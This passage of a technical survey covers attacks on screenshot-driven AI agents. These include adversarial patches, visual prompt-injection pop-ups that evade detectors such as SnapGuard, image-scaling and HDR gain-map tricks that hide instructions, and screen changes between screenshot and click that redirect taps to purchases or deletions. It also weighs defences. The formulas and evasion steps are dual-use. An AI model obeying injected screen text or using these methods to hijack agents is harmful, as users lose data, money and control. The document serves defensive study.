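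Liu, Sun and colleagues used two sites they controlled, a GitHub project page and a copy of the Chinese programming blog CSDN. The 15 malicious goals included copying a private key and stopping a network service. Combining these goals with the two sites and four harmless user tasks produced 120 cases for each of five openly available models. The researchers measured whether the model's output contained the full malicious command, whether the runtime's parser recognised it as the intended action, and whether the computer's final state showed the intended effect. They reported the results as percentages of all cases.

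| Model | Command in output | Parsed as intended action | Effect on computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All 600 cases | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

Several kinds of failure made the attack less effective. Aguvis-7B often wrote explanations or broken fragments that the parser could not use, and EvoCUA-8B kept inspecting the page instead of acting. Some commands that the parser accepted went to the wrong window or arrived incomplete. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the command every time but clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself, so it never did any damage.

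Liu, Sun and colleagues sometimes describe the output measure as a test on stored screenshots. A live page adds rendering, cropping and compression, which disturb the pattern and may also explain part of the first drop.

These losses offer little reassurance, because they mostly came from agents' clumsiness rather than from agents recognising an attack. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with other injections: agents attempted up to 92.5 percent of the malicious tasks but often lacked the ability to finish them. A more capable agent that was just as easy to mislead would do more harm. The user might also fail to notice the attack if the agent still completed the task they had requested. In one AgentHijack case, the agent copied the target file and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for.

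The test favoured the attacker. Liu, Sun and colleagues tuned each patch on the same model and page designs they tested it on. The 20.3 percent success rate therefore applies to an attacker who has the model's weights and knows where the image will appear. In a separate test, the patch produced the command in 11 of 12 trials at its original position and in none of 96 trials at eight positions around it. All four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, which was also the first step of every attack. More than half of the 122 full successes came from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B.

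### Searching the screenshot for an attack

Since the deception is in the screenshot, a separate program could look for it before the agent acts. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, April 2026) describes such a detector, which combines two signals and needs no large model.

The first is a measure of visual detail. If *g* is the strength of the brightness change at each pixel, SnapGuard calculates its variance over the whole image:

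φ = mean(*g*²) − (mean *g*)².

A busy web page scores high on the first signal, while large plain areas lower the score. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard treats anything below 4,450 as suspicious. For the second signal, it extracts the text from the screenshot twice, once unchanged and once with near-white areas inverted to bring out faint writing. It then searches for phrases that ask for clicks or passwords, invite the reader to follow a link, or try to override instructions.

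Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack and 948 harmless ones. It detected 66 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 9 percent of the harmless images. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.75. GPT-4o, prompted to look for injections, scored 0.71. It detected fewer attacks but raised no false alarms, and it took 14.5 seconds per image compared with SnapGuard's 1.8.

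The individual results behind the averages vary widely. SnapGuard caught about four fifths of the VPI-Bench attacks but only 13 percent of the instances of a screenshot-based attack that makes subtle changes to pixels. Its false alarm rate on full screenshots was 14 percent, which is high for a check that has to run at every step.

All eight attacks were older than SnapGuard, so none tried to evade it, and Du and colleagues left adaptive attackers to future work. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran that test in November in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. The button led to a malicious page or download, but the link's address appeared only in the page's code. The researchers counted an agent as compromised if it requested the download, typed into the attacker's sign-in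 page or granted a permission.

The adaptive attacker knew how SnapGuard worked and had up to ten attempts per page to reword the pop-up and change the background, using SnapGuard's measurements as feedback. The agents used the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Share of runs compromised (%) | Browser agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard, fixed attack | 15.9 | 24.3 |
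| SnapGuard, adaptive attack | 80.6 | 78.3 |

SnapGuard has this weakness because nearly all of its alarms for the fixed attack came from its measure of visual detail, which an attacker can raise with a busier background. The text search found little, because a request to sign in again looks the same whether it is legitimate or not.

Training a detector on the attacks did not solve this either. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. This reduced compromises to zero, but WARD then flagged 39 percent of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 77 percent for the browser agent. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. In these attacks, the screenshot doesn't show the most important fact, where the button leads.

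### Deceptive content and altered captures

None of these attacks breaks the trust assumption, because the screenshot is accurate and the click lands on the element the model chose. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent performs the action it intended but misuses its authority.

A perfect capture pipeline would therefore not stop any of these attacks. It would deliver the pop-up to the model exactly as the page displayed it, and a signature on the screenshot would authenticate a malicious patch along with everything else. Accurate capture might even help the attacker, because a patch depends on its fine pattern reaching the model intact. Aichberger and colleagues suggest cropping, blurring or recompressing screenshots as a defence, although this could make the agent less accurate.

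An independent view of the screen can help distinguish deceptive content from an altered capture. If the view matches the screenshot and the agent was still misled, the content was deceptive, and a defence has to assess that content or limit what the agent may do. Aichberger and colleagues propose a checker that receives only the user's request and the planned action, so that no image can influence it. This could work for an agent that writes programs, but not for one that returns only click coordinates. If the independent view differs from the screenshot, the capture has been altered, and even a model with perfect judgement would be using the wrong image.

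Some attacks fall between deceptive content and altered captures. Examples include images whose hidden text appears only after resizing, and phone overlays too faint for the owner to notice but still present in the frame buffer.

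## 2025 onward: images that change when they are resized or converted

Shrinking an image normally removes only some detail. But an attacker who knows how a program shrinks images can construct one that becomes a different picture at the smaller size. The model may then receive a picture of a dog when a person who inspects the original sees a cat.

Xiao and colleagues described this attack in 2019, and researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig explained a year later why it works. It then targeted image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Many work only on images of one small size, such as 224×224 pixels, so they shrink almost every image they receive.

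### Hiding a small picture in a large one

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker has a large, harmless source image *S* and a small target image *T* that the model should receive. They look for the smallest change Δ to the source that makes its reduced version match the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε.

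The attack minimises the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, while keeping each pixel of the reduced image within ε of the target and every value in the altered image between 0 and 255. Common resizing methods compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of the original pixels, with fixed weights, so standard software can solve the problem.

The formula for a scaling attack does not include the model, so the attack, unlike the patches of Aichberger and colleagues, works on any model that receives the reduced image. The attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the output size, and can work out both by sending test images to the system.

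An attack on nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, doesn't require optimisation. This method copies individual pixels from a regular grid and ignores the rest. If it shrinks each side by a factor of four, it keeps one pixel from every 4×4 block, or 6.25 percent of the pixels. A 2560×1600 image has 4,096,000 pixels, and its 640×400 version consists of 256,000 of these. The attacker overwrites those pixels with the target image and leaves the other 93.75 percent unchanged.

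Suppose one block is a uniform light grey with a value of 200, and the target is black at that point. The attacker changes one pixel from 200 to 0, and the model receives a black pixel. A person looking at the large image sees roughly the block's average, (15 × 200 + 0)/16 = 187.5, a slightly darker grey.

### Why the resizing method matters

Other methods calculate each new pixel from a window of old ones. Bilinear scaling uses a 2×2 window, and bicubic scaling uses a 4×4 window with weights that follow a cubic curve. If the window is σ pixels wide and resizing shrinks each side by a factor of β, at most a fraction (σ/β)² of the original pixels can affect the result. The table shows this limit for windows of fixed width and for area scaling, which takes a plain average of the whole block.

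| Method | Window width | Sides divided by 2 | Sides divided by 4 | Sides divided by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 100% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Area | β | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Bilinear and bicubic scaling give the most weight to pixels near the centre of the window, so an attacker can concentrate the changes there. But as more pixels contribute, the attacker has to change more of them, and the hidden picture begins to show in the large image.

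The underlying problem is aliasing. When samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern, they can produce a false, coarser one, and the attacker designs the fine pattern to produce the picture they want. Antialiasing widens the window in proportion to the reduction, so no pixels are skipped. With area scaling, the attacker can turn the grey block black only by making all 16 pixels black, which anyone would see.

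Quiring and colleagues found this protection in only some software. Pillow, a Python imaging library, widened its windows for bilinear and bicubic scaling, while OpenCV and TensorFlow kept theirs fixed. However, the version of Pillow they examined used nearest-neighbour scaling by default. In tests on photographs, attacks on all three libraries usually made a classifier recognise the target. The researchers also asked 36 people what they saw in the large images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the reduction factor exceeded five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always noticed them. Attacks tailored to area scaling also fooled the classifier but largely overwrote the source image.

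Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter for systems that have to keep a vulnerable resizing method. Before the image is resized, the filter replaces each pixel that the method will read with the median of its neighbours, so an attacker must change about half of those neighbours to control the result. The filter stopped every standard attack, and the classifier again recognised the original object in at least 99.6 percent of the attack images.

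*Decamouflage* (2020) argued that such filtering degrades the image and proposed detecting attacks instead. This degradation probably matters more for screenshots than for photographs, because the strokes of small letters fill less than half of their surroundings and a median filter would tend to erase them. Quiring, Müller and Rieck also developed detection methods in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023). Their methods reliably caught attacks that replaced the whole reduced image, even when the attacker adapted to them, and performed well when only a small part changed.

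All this work came before any known attack outside research. When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the filter that August, Konrad Rieck, one of its developers, said he knew of no reported attacks.

### Tests on commercial AI products

A model that follows written instructions and can use tools is a more rewarding target for attackers than an image classifier. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that text hidden in this way could control such systems. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* lists successful attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and programming interface, the developer platform Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark.

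The researchers first had to identify each product's resizing method. To do this, they sent test images of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which each method distorts differently. For bicubic scaling, they hid the message in a picture with large dark areas. They brightened the pixels in these areas that this method weights most heavily, except where the letters would appear. When the picture was shrunk, the background turned red and the letters stayed black, with far more contrast than at full size. Trail of Bits released Anamorpher, a tool that produces such images.

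In the most serious case, a user gave the Gemini command-line tool a harmless-looking image, and the hidden text made it send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The attack required a connection to Zapier, a service that lets AI systems operate other applications. It also required a setting, on by default in the configuration for Zapier's server, that marked the server as trusted and let the tool carry out every Zapier action without asking the user. If the tool had asked for confirmation, the hidden text would still have reached the model, but the user could have refused to send the data.

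The user could not have seen the text because the command-line tool offered no preview. Vertex AI Studio displayed only the full-size original. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. It says a system that does transform images should show users the version the model receives, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. Even more important, according to the company, text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

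A preview works well for someone who uploads one photograph, but it's less practical for an agent that takes a new screenshot every few clicks, because nobody will look at every preview. The nearest equivalent is probably a log of the images exactly as the runtime sent them.

The tests show that the attack worked on these products, but not how often. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) gives success rates for a program that repeatedly adjusted an image according to Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, but the study used only 20 images, and its figures are too inconsistent to show how reliable such attacks are. The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5 percent, while the results section reports 87 and 91 percent for the two search methods. The paper also reports an average of 23 rounds of adjustment but only about 12 queries to the model, although each round should need at least one query.

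### Hidden text that antialiasing doesn't remove

Antialiasing defeats attacks that depend on a few isolated pixels, but it doesn't stop attacks that build letters into the image's broad pattern of light and dark. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (November 2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues used an image generator to work letters into scenes such as dense foliage or woven fabric. The texture obscures the letters at full size, but shrinking the image smooths out the texture and makes the letters easier to read.

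Zhao and colleagues tested 300 such images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack succeeded if the model missed the hidden text at 512×512 pixels but reported it after the image was shrunk. On average, this happened in 59 percent of cases at 64×64 pixels, 18 percent at 128×128, 7 percent at 224×224 and 6 percent at 336×336, so the attack mainly works when the reduction is extreme. Success was judged by the models' answers, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that a person would miss the text.

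In a separate test with an open Qwen model, ordinary preprocessing made almost no difference to how often the attacks succeeded. Without a defence, 68 of 100 attacks succeeded, compared with 67 after area scaling, a median filter or slight blurring, and 69 after JPEG compression followed by area scaling.

Zhao and colleagues got better results with ScaleGuard, which compares the original image with nine smaller versions, made with three resizing methods at three sizes each. It rejects an image if text absent from the original appears consistently in the smaller versions. On 70 new attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 61 to 24 percent. Against an attacker who retrained the image generator on examples that evaded ScaleGuard, the rate fell from 43 to 15 percent. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests. However, it has to examine ten versions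 of every image, which could be slow for an agent that takes many screenshots.

### Two pictures in one HDR file

An image can also change without being resized. A high dynamic range (HDR) display can show brighter highlights than a standard dynamic range (SDR) one. To work on both, many newer photo files contain a standard picture and a gain map, a second image that specifies how much to brighten or darken each pixel for HDR. Software that doesn't support gain maps shows only the standard picture. The two versions normally show the same scene, but the format doesn't require this.

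Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, from November, use the gain map to turn one picture into a completely different one. If *B* is a colour value in the standard picture, from 0 to 1, and *g* is the gain, an HDR viewer displays

*H* = (*B* + δ) × 2<sup>*wg*</sup> − δ.

The attacker sets the small offset δ to 1/64. The weight *w* is 0 on a standard display and 1 when the viewer applies the full gain. To display a chosen value *T* at full gain, the attacker solves the equation for *g*:

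*g* = log<sub>2</sub>((*T* + δ)/(*B* + δ)).

To turn white (*B* = 1) into black (*T* = 0), the gain must be log<sub>2</sub>(1/65) ≈ −6.02. The viewer then calculates (65/64)/65 − 1/64 = 0. The opposite change needs a gain of +6.02. Without the offset, a value of 0 would stay 0 however large the gain was. By solving the equation for each pixel and colour, the attacker can combine any two pictures of the same size without access to a model.

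A display's headroom is the ratio of its greatest available brightness to normal white. If the headroom is low, the viewer may apply only part of the gain and show a mixture of both pictures. The file specifies the headroom at which full gain begins, and Shen and colleagues set this to 1.01 so that almost any HDR display would show the full gain. Their Apple display had a headroom of 1.2 by default. With a threshold of 1.5, the gain's weight on that display would have been log 1.2 / log 1.5 ≈ 0.45, and traces of the standard picture would have remained. Ten people compared the files made with the 1.01 setting to the original pictures on HDR devices and saw no difference.

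### Five agents and the HDR files

The researchers tested five agents on 120 cases in each of two settings. In the moderation setting, the user asked the agent to choose images suitable for a general audience, such as images for a newsletter or product catalogue. The standard picture was harmless, but the HDR picture was sexual. The attack succeeded if the agent published the file with its gain map intact.

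In the task setting, the user asked the agent to send an email, schedule an event or choose a product using information in an image. The HDR picture contained the correct details, such as the recipient's address, while the standard picture contained false details chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded if the agent acted on the false details. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Agent | Model | Moderation | Task |
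|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3 | 100 |
| ZCode | GLM-5.3 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K3 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31.7 | 95 |

These recent agents interpreted the standard picture correctly, but they failed often because they generally examined nothing else. Claude Code, ZCode and Kimi Code often checked the image again, but usually looked at the same version. In two moderation cases, Claude Code noticed that the file was unusually large, inspected the gain map and found the hidden picture.

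DeepSeek Harness resisted more attacks because it inspected the files more thoroughly. In the moderation setting, it repeatedly reconsidered whether the images were suitable and examined their metadata, which stopped 82 of the 120 attacks. It averaged 42 tool calls and 7.8 minutes per case, compared with 8 to 11 calls and about a minute for the others. In the task setting, it recovered the correct details from the HDR picture in only six cases, averaging 24 minutes each. An agent probably has more reason to investigate a file when it is told to publish only suitable images than when it reads an ordinary-looking email address.

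A dedicated check by Shen and colleagues uses far fewer resources. It compares the structure of the two pictures after removing the brightness differences that a genuine HDR photo would have. The check flagged all 600 attack images and only one of 134 real phone photographs. When they tried to evade it by changing individual characters, one of 100 attempts succeeded. A service can also avoid the problem by giving the user and the agent the same version of the picture. The researchers reported the weakness to the affected companies, and one large social media platform rated it highly severe and paid them a reward.

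### From image files to live screenshots

In most of these tests, the AI system received an image file from the attacker. But a computer-using agent receives an image on a web page as part of a screenshot, which makes a scaling attack considerably harder.

An attacker who supplies a file can increase the reduction factor by making the image as large as the system accepts. With a screenshot, the factor depends on the agent's screen. Reducing a 2560×1600 screenshot to 1280×800 gives a factor of only two, and at that factor even bilinear scaling with a fixed window can use every pixel. Reducing a 5120×2880 screenshot to 1280×720 would give a factor of four. A web page can contain a much larger image, but the browser shrinks it before it reaches the frame buffer, so a person looking at the same screen would also see the hidden picture.

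The altered pixels must also line up with those that the resizing method keeps. Nearest-neighbour scaling by a factor of four has 16 possible alignments, and only one works. If the page scrolls by one pixel, the method copies unaltered pixels and the hidden picture disappears. The browser must also show the image at its exact size, and lossy compression must not change the pixels before resizing. Letters built into the broad pattern of an image would tolerate small shifts better, but they need a larger reduction in image size.

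A developer can rule out this kind of attack by giving the agent a virtual display at a size the model accepts, so screenshots need no resizing. Where that isn't possible, area scaling stops the attacks based on isolated pixels. An agent that can zoom in on part of the screen at full resolution can also compare that view with the resized screenshot.

An HDR attack on a screenshot would depend on where the system applies the gain map. If the browser applies it before the capture, the agent should receive the same picture that a person at that screen sees. An agent on a virtual display without HDR would receive the standard picture, while its user could open the same page on an HDR laptop and see the HDR version. The screenshot would match the agent's own screen, so comparing the two would not reveal the attack.

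None of these studies clearly demonstrates either effect in a live screenshot. Zhao and colleagues came closest when they placed their images on web pages with harmless and attacker-controlled buttons. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68 percent of cases (37 percent in the baseline), and GPT-4o did so in 30 percent (13 percent in the baseline). But Gemini took a relevant harmful action in only 4.0 percent of cases (2.3 percent in the baseline), and GPT-4o in 3.7 percent (1.7 percent in the baseline). With 300 images, that is five more harmful actions for Gemini and six more for GPT-4o, which could easily be chance. The test also doesn't show that resizing revealed the text, because an agent might have read it at full size.

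Other attacks have reached agents through screenshots without relying on resizing or conversion. Liu and colleagues, for example, displayed the *AgentHijack* patches on live pages. Zhang and colleagues describe a phone attack in which text hidden in an image's colour channels enters the agent's screenshot when the owner views the image.

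## January to April 2026: screens that change after the screenshot

A screenshot can be accurate when the runtime takes it and out of date when the agent acts on it. The observation-to-action gap often lasts several seconds, and the screen can change during that time. An attacker can exploit this gap without faking the screenshot or adding misleading text. The model chooses the right button from a genuine screenshot and gives the right coordinates, but something else is at those coordinates by the time the click arrives.

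Under Jiang and colleagues' binding condition, the screen changes during the gap and the same action then refers to a different element or value. Most changes meet only the first half of this condition. In November 2026, Su, Shao and colleagues measured both halves in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, running MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 100 ordinary desktop tasks with no attacker. The screen changed noticeably during the gap in 17.4 percent of steps, but the area around the target changed in only 1.2 percent of the actions aimed at a particular spot. An attacker therefore has to reliably cause a change that rarely happens by chance.

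Jones and colleagues warned in July 2025 that agents plan from static snapshots. Between January and April 2026, three studies tested how well an attacker could exploit this on phones, web pages and a desktop.

### Action rebinding on Android

Android keeps apps apart, and an app needs permission to send text messages or use the camera. An agent that operates the phone through its screen can work across apps and do both. In January, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind the Gap* how an app without any such permission can use the agent's abilities, in an attack they call action rebinding.

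In their example, the attacker has made a working notes app, and the phone's owner asks the agent to write a note in it. The agent takes a screenshot of the app, which shows an ordinary button for a new note. While the model is working, the notes app brings a shopping app to the front, which Android allows without special permission. The attacker measured the position of the shopping app's purchase button on a similar phone and put the new-note button in exactly the same place, so the agent's tap buys the item.

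The attacker often needs to redirect more than one tap. After the first, the agent's next screenshot shows the wrong app, so the agent usually returns to the notes app to try again, and the attacker can redirect that tap too. Android preserves the other app's screen in the meantime, so the attacker can continue where the last tap left off. Some agents go back by tapping an arrow in the corner, so the notes app covers the arrow with a notification that reopens the notes app when tapped. Restricting an agent to certain apps made the attack easier, because the agent then returned to the notes app by the most direct route.

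Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents on 15 tasks, such as sending a text message, uninstalling an app and deleting files. They used the model qwen3-vl-plus where an agent allowed a choice, while AutoGLM ran on its own model. The attack succeeded in 80 of the 90 combinations of agent and task and failed in eight, and the agents did not support the other two. Redirecting a single tap always worked. The attack failed against AppAgent on five longer tasks because AppAgent selects its targets from a list of interface elements that omits notifications.

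Confirmation dialogs were a bigger obstacle. When a dialog requested confirmation to delete the selected files, the agents confirmed in only one of 60 trials. The researchers then changed the notes app so that it first displayed a false message that the cache was full and needed clearing, and the agents confirmed in 34 of 60 trials. The paper's summary gives the increase as from 0 to 100 percent, but only AutoGLM reached 100. This part of the attack relies on deception as well as timing, because the model sees the dialog and has to accept the false explanation.

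The average gap, measured for five of the agents on three tasks each, ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. The gap was predictable for some agents. Mobiagent's average varied only between 5.50 and 5.58 seconds, so an attacker could set the delay in advance.

The attack works only if the owner installs the attacker's app and sends the agent to it. The researchers also chose target apps known to keep their state. Anyone watching the phone would see the apps switch, but a malware scanner has little to find because the app contains no code that sends messages or deletes files. None of the 67 scanners on the VirusTotal service flagged it.

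### Web pages that change during planning

A web page can change itself, so an attacker on the web doesn't need an app on the victim's device. A click may go astray even without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues describe the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads over part of the page shortly after the page appears, so that a click meant for the article opens the advertisement.

DynWeb, a benchmark published in March, has nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule. The researchers added five real websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance, and ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

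| What changes | Cases | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
| Data | 7 | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | 2 | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Each agent either failed every case of a given kind or passed every one. Only Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use withstood layout changes. They click on page elements by reference, so a shift in the layout doesn't redirect their clicks. Midscene also reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed like the agents that use only screenshots. So for layout changes, how an agent clicks matters more than how it reads the page. Clicking by reference doesn't help when the button stays the same but the price beside it changes.

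The uniform results show that these agents did not check the page again before acting. They don't show how often agents would fail in normal use, because the artificial pages were designed to change while the model was planning. The failures also differ in seriousness. Buying a ticket above the user's limit is much worse than having to try again after a password expires, or reporting a Bitcoin price that is a few seconds old, which one real-site case counts as a failure.

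### Monitoring the page until the click

Jiang and colleagues' defence uses two standard browser features. One records changes to the page's structure, its text and selected attributes, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. The other records when a visible element changes size. Both start when the agent observes the page and run while the model plans. Just before the action, the runtime checks the records. If they are empty, it carries out the action; otherwise, it cancels it and alerts the user.

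The researchers added this check to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each case ten times. Without the check, the agent failed in all 14 cases, even with a warning in its prompt, but it never failed once the check was added. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model took 5 to 15 seconds.

About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the action. To exploit this interval, an attacker must guess when the model will finish. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to be anything from *a* to *b* seconds, and the leftover interval lasts *w* seconds. A change scheduled for time *t* works only if planning ends between *t* − *w* and *t*, so the attacker's best chance is

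*w*/(*b* − *a*) = 0.13/(15 − 10) = 2.6 percent

for an agent that plans for 10 to 15 seconds. In practice, the attack worked less often than this simple model predicts. It succeeded in two of 1,000 trials when the page changed after 13 seconds, and in three of 1,000 when it changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds. An attacker can't quietly keep trying either, because a change that comes too early sets off the alert.

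Such a strict rule also stops the agent when a change is harmless. If an advertisement refreshes at the bottom of the page, the runtime cancels a click at the top. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they measured only prevented failures and added time. On a page where prices update every few seconds, an agent that plans for ten seconds might hardly ever get to click.

### Overlays and raised windows on the desktop

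A monitor inside a web page can't detect a window that another program opens in front of the browser. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, April 2026) studied this case. Xu first timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a set of test tasks for computer-using agents, in an Ubuntu virtual machine. The gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Later papers cite 6.51 seconds as the typical gap on OSWorld, but with only ten tasks and a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from about 3.9 to 9.1 seconds.

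Xu's attacker already runs a program in the user's session, without administrator rights. On X11, the Linux display system Xu used, such a program can normally produce its own clicks, so the threat is less striking than on Android. Qian and colleagues similarly say that hijacking another app is optional for a desktop attacker, while on Android an app without permissions has to go through the agent. A desktop attacker would gain mainly by making the action look like the agent's own.

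In each trial, the attacking program changed the screen one second after the screenshot. Xu tried three kinds of change:

- An overlay appeared as a banner in the corner, a warning dialog in the centre or a window covering the whole screen.
- A small window, hidden until then, came to the front over the "Place Order" button of a test shop.
- A transparent element covered the shop's page and sent the order form to the attacker's address when the agent clicked.

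The banner and the dialog never redirected a click by Claude. The banner was too far from the target, and the dialog usually led the agent to report that it could not proceed. The other changes were more effective. This table gives the success rates in percent.

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen overlay | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Raised window | 100 | 57.8 | 0 |
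| Transparent page element | 100 | 91.1 | 100 |

The raised window worked every time on Claude because Xu had placed it where Claude clicks. GPT-4o tended to click about 50 pixels lower, and Qwen3.6-plus clicked just below the window's bottom edge. Xu expects an attacker could move the window to suit each model, which is plausible, but he didn't test it. The larger targets did not require such precision.

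### Three comparisons before each click

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the one the model used. Any of its three layers can cancel the action.

The first layer compares two captures of the 160×160-pixel square around the click target. It calculates their structural similarity, a score that reflects brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. The runtime cancels the click if the score is below 0.92. In harmless trials, the score stayed between 0.97 and 1.

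The second layer compares everything outside that square. It counts the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, and cancels the click if they make up more than 0.2 percent of the area. On a 1920×1080 screen, that area has 2,048,000 pixels, so the limit is 4,096 pixels, equivalent to a 64×64 patch. A blinking cursor or a clock changes fewer pixels than that.

The third layer compares the lists of open windows and cancels the click if a new window has a word such as "security", "alert" or "warning" in its title. Xu found that the layer did not detect the raised window, which was already open but hidden. An attacker could presumably also get past this layer by giving a new window a title without such words.

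With Claude, each change was tested in 45 trials:

| Change on the screen | Stopped around the target | Stopped by the whole-screen comparison | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner banner | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Warning dialog | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Full-screen overlay | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Raised window | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparent page element | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The defence stopped all 180 overlay and window trials, but half of those used the banner or the dialog, which had not redirected any of Claude's clicks even without the defence. It stopped only one trial with the transparent element, and Xu attributes that success to an unrelated animation in the browser.

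Xu argues that all the layers are necessary, but the trials only partly support this. The window list didn't decide the outcome of any trial. According to Xu, only the first layer could catch the raised window, because the change was confined to the square around the target. But his coordinates suggest that the window extended 90 pixels beyond the square and was 80 pixels high, so up to 7,200 pixels changed outside it, well over the limit of 4,096. The first layer would still be needed against a smaller window.

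### Why pixels can't reveal a transparent element

A browser keeps a page's elements in a stacking order and uses it for two separate purposes. To draw the page, it mixes the colours at each point. For an element with opacity α over the rest of the page, the result is

colour = α × element + (1 − α) × page.

If α is 0, only the page's colour remains. The browser normally sends a click to the topmost element at that point, even if that element is completely transparent. The element therefore changes where the click goes without changing any pixels.

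The two screenshots are identical, as they would be on a harmless page where nothing had happened, so comparing them cannot distinguish the two cases. The check must either allow the click or block every click on an unchanged page. A sharper image, a lower threshold or a better vision model would not help.

The same problem occurs without an attacker. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of faults in agent software from October, describes an agent called UI-TARS-desktop. The agent's screenshot shows the target but not which window will receive the click, so the click can go to the wrong window. The study attributes 26.3 percent of the failures it examined to screen information that was missing, stale or not tied to the live target.

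Xu proposes a fourth layer that would check the page's DOM, where a transparent element does appear. Jiang and colleagues' monitor checks the DOM, but neither study tested it against Xu's element. A DOM monitor can also miss some changes, since a page's script can change what a button does without altering its text, size or attributes.

A before-and-after comparison also fails if the deception is there from the start. Jones and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator agent on a page where the visible button to enter a blog was aligned with a hidden payment form, and the agent's click submitted the form. They classify this as a TOCTOU problem, but the attack as they describe it doesn't require the page to change. A runtime with access to the page could instead query the browser for the top element at the click point. OpenAI has since introduced mitigations.

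### False alarms and a slower check

Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but this result is compatible with a false alarm in nearly one trial out of ten. If *p* is the true rate of false alarms, the chance of seeing none in 30 independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095. The perfect score against attacks needs similar caution, because the 180 trials repeated a few set-ups and are weak evidence about attacks that look different. The margin was also narrow under the raised-window attack, where the highest similarity score across the three models was 0.89, against a threshold of 0.92.

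Su and colleagues later rebuilt the defence from Xu's description and ran it without an attacker. On their 100 desktop tasks with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, it cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps, or about one per task. Some of these cancellations may have been correct, because the screen may have changed in a way that mattered. They did no measurable harm in this test, where the agent completed 67.3 percent of the tasks with the defence and 66.3 percent without it.

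The check did worse on 49 web tasks with pages that keep changing. Success fell from 39.5 to 33.3 percent with MiMo-V2.6-Flash and from 34.7 to 32.0 percent with Qwen3.8-27B. Results varied by four to six points between runs, so neither drop is conclusive by itself. The drop was larger on live dashboards, where success with MiMo-V2.6-Flash fell from 70.4 to 51.9 percent. Su and colleagues' explanation is that comparing pixels can't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. They were testing the check as a competitor to their own method.

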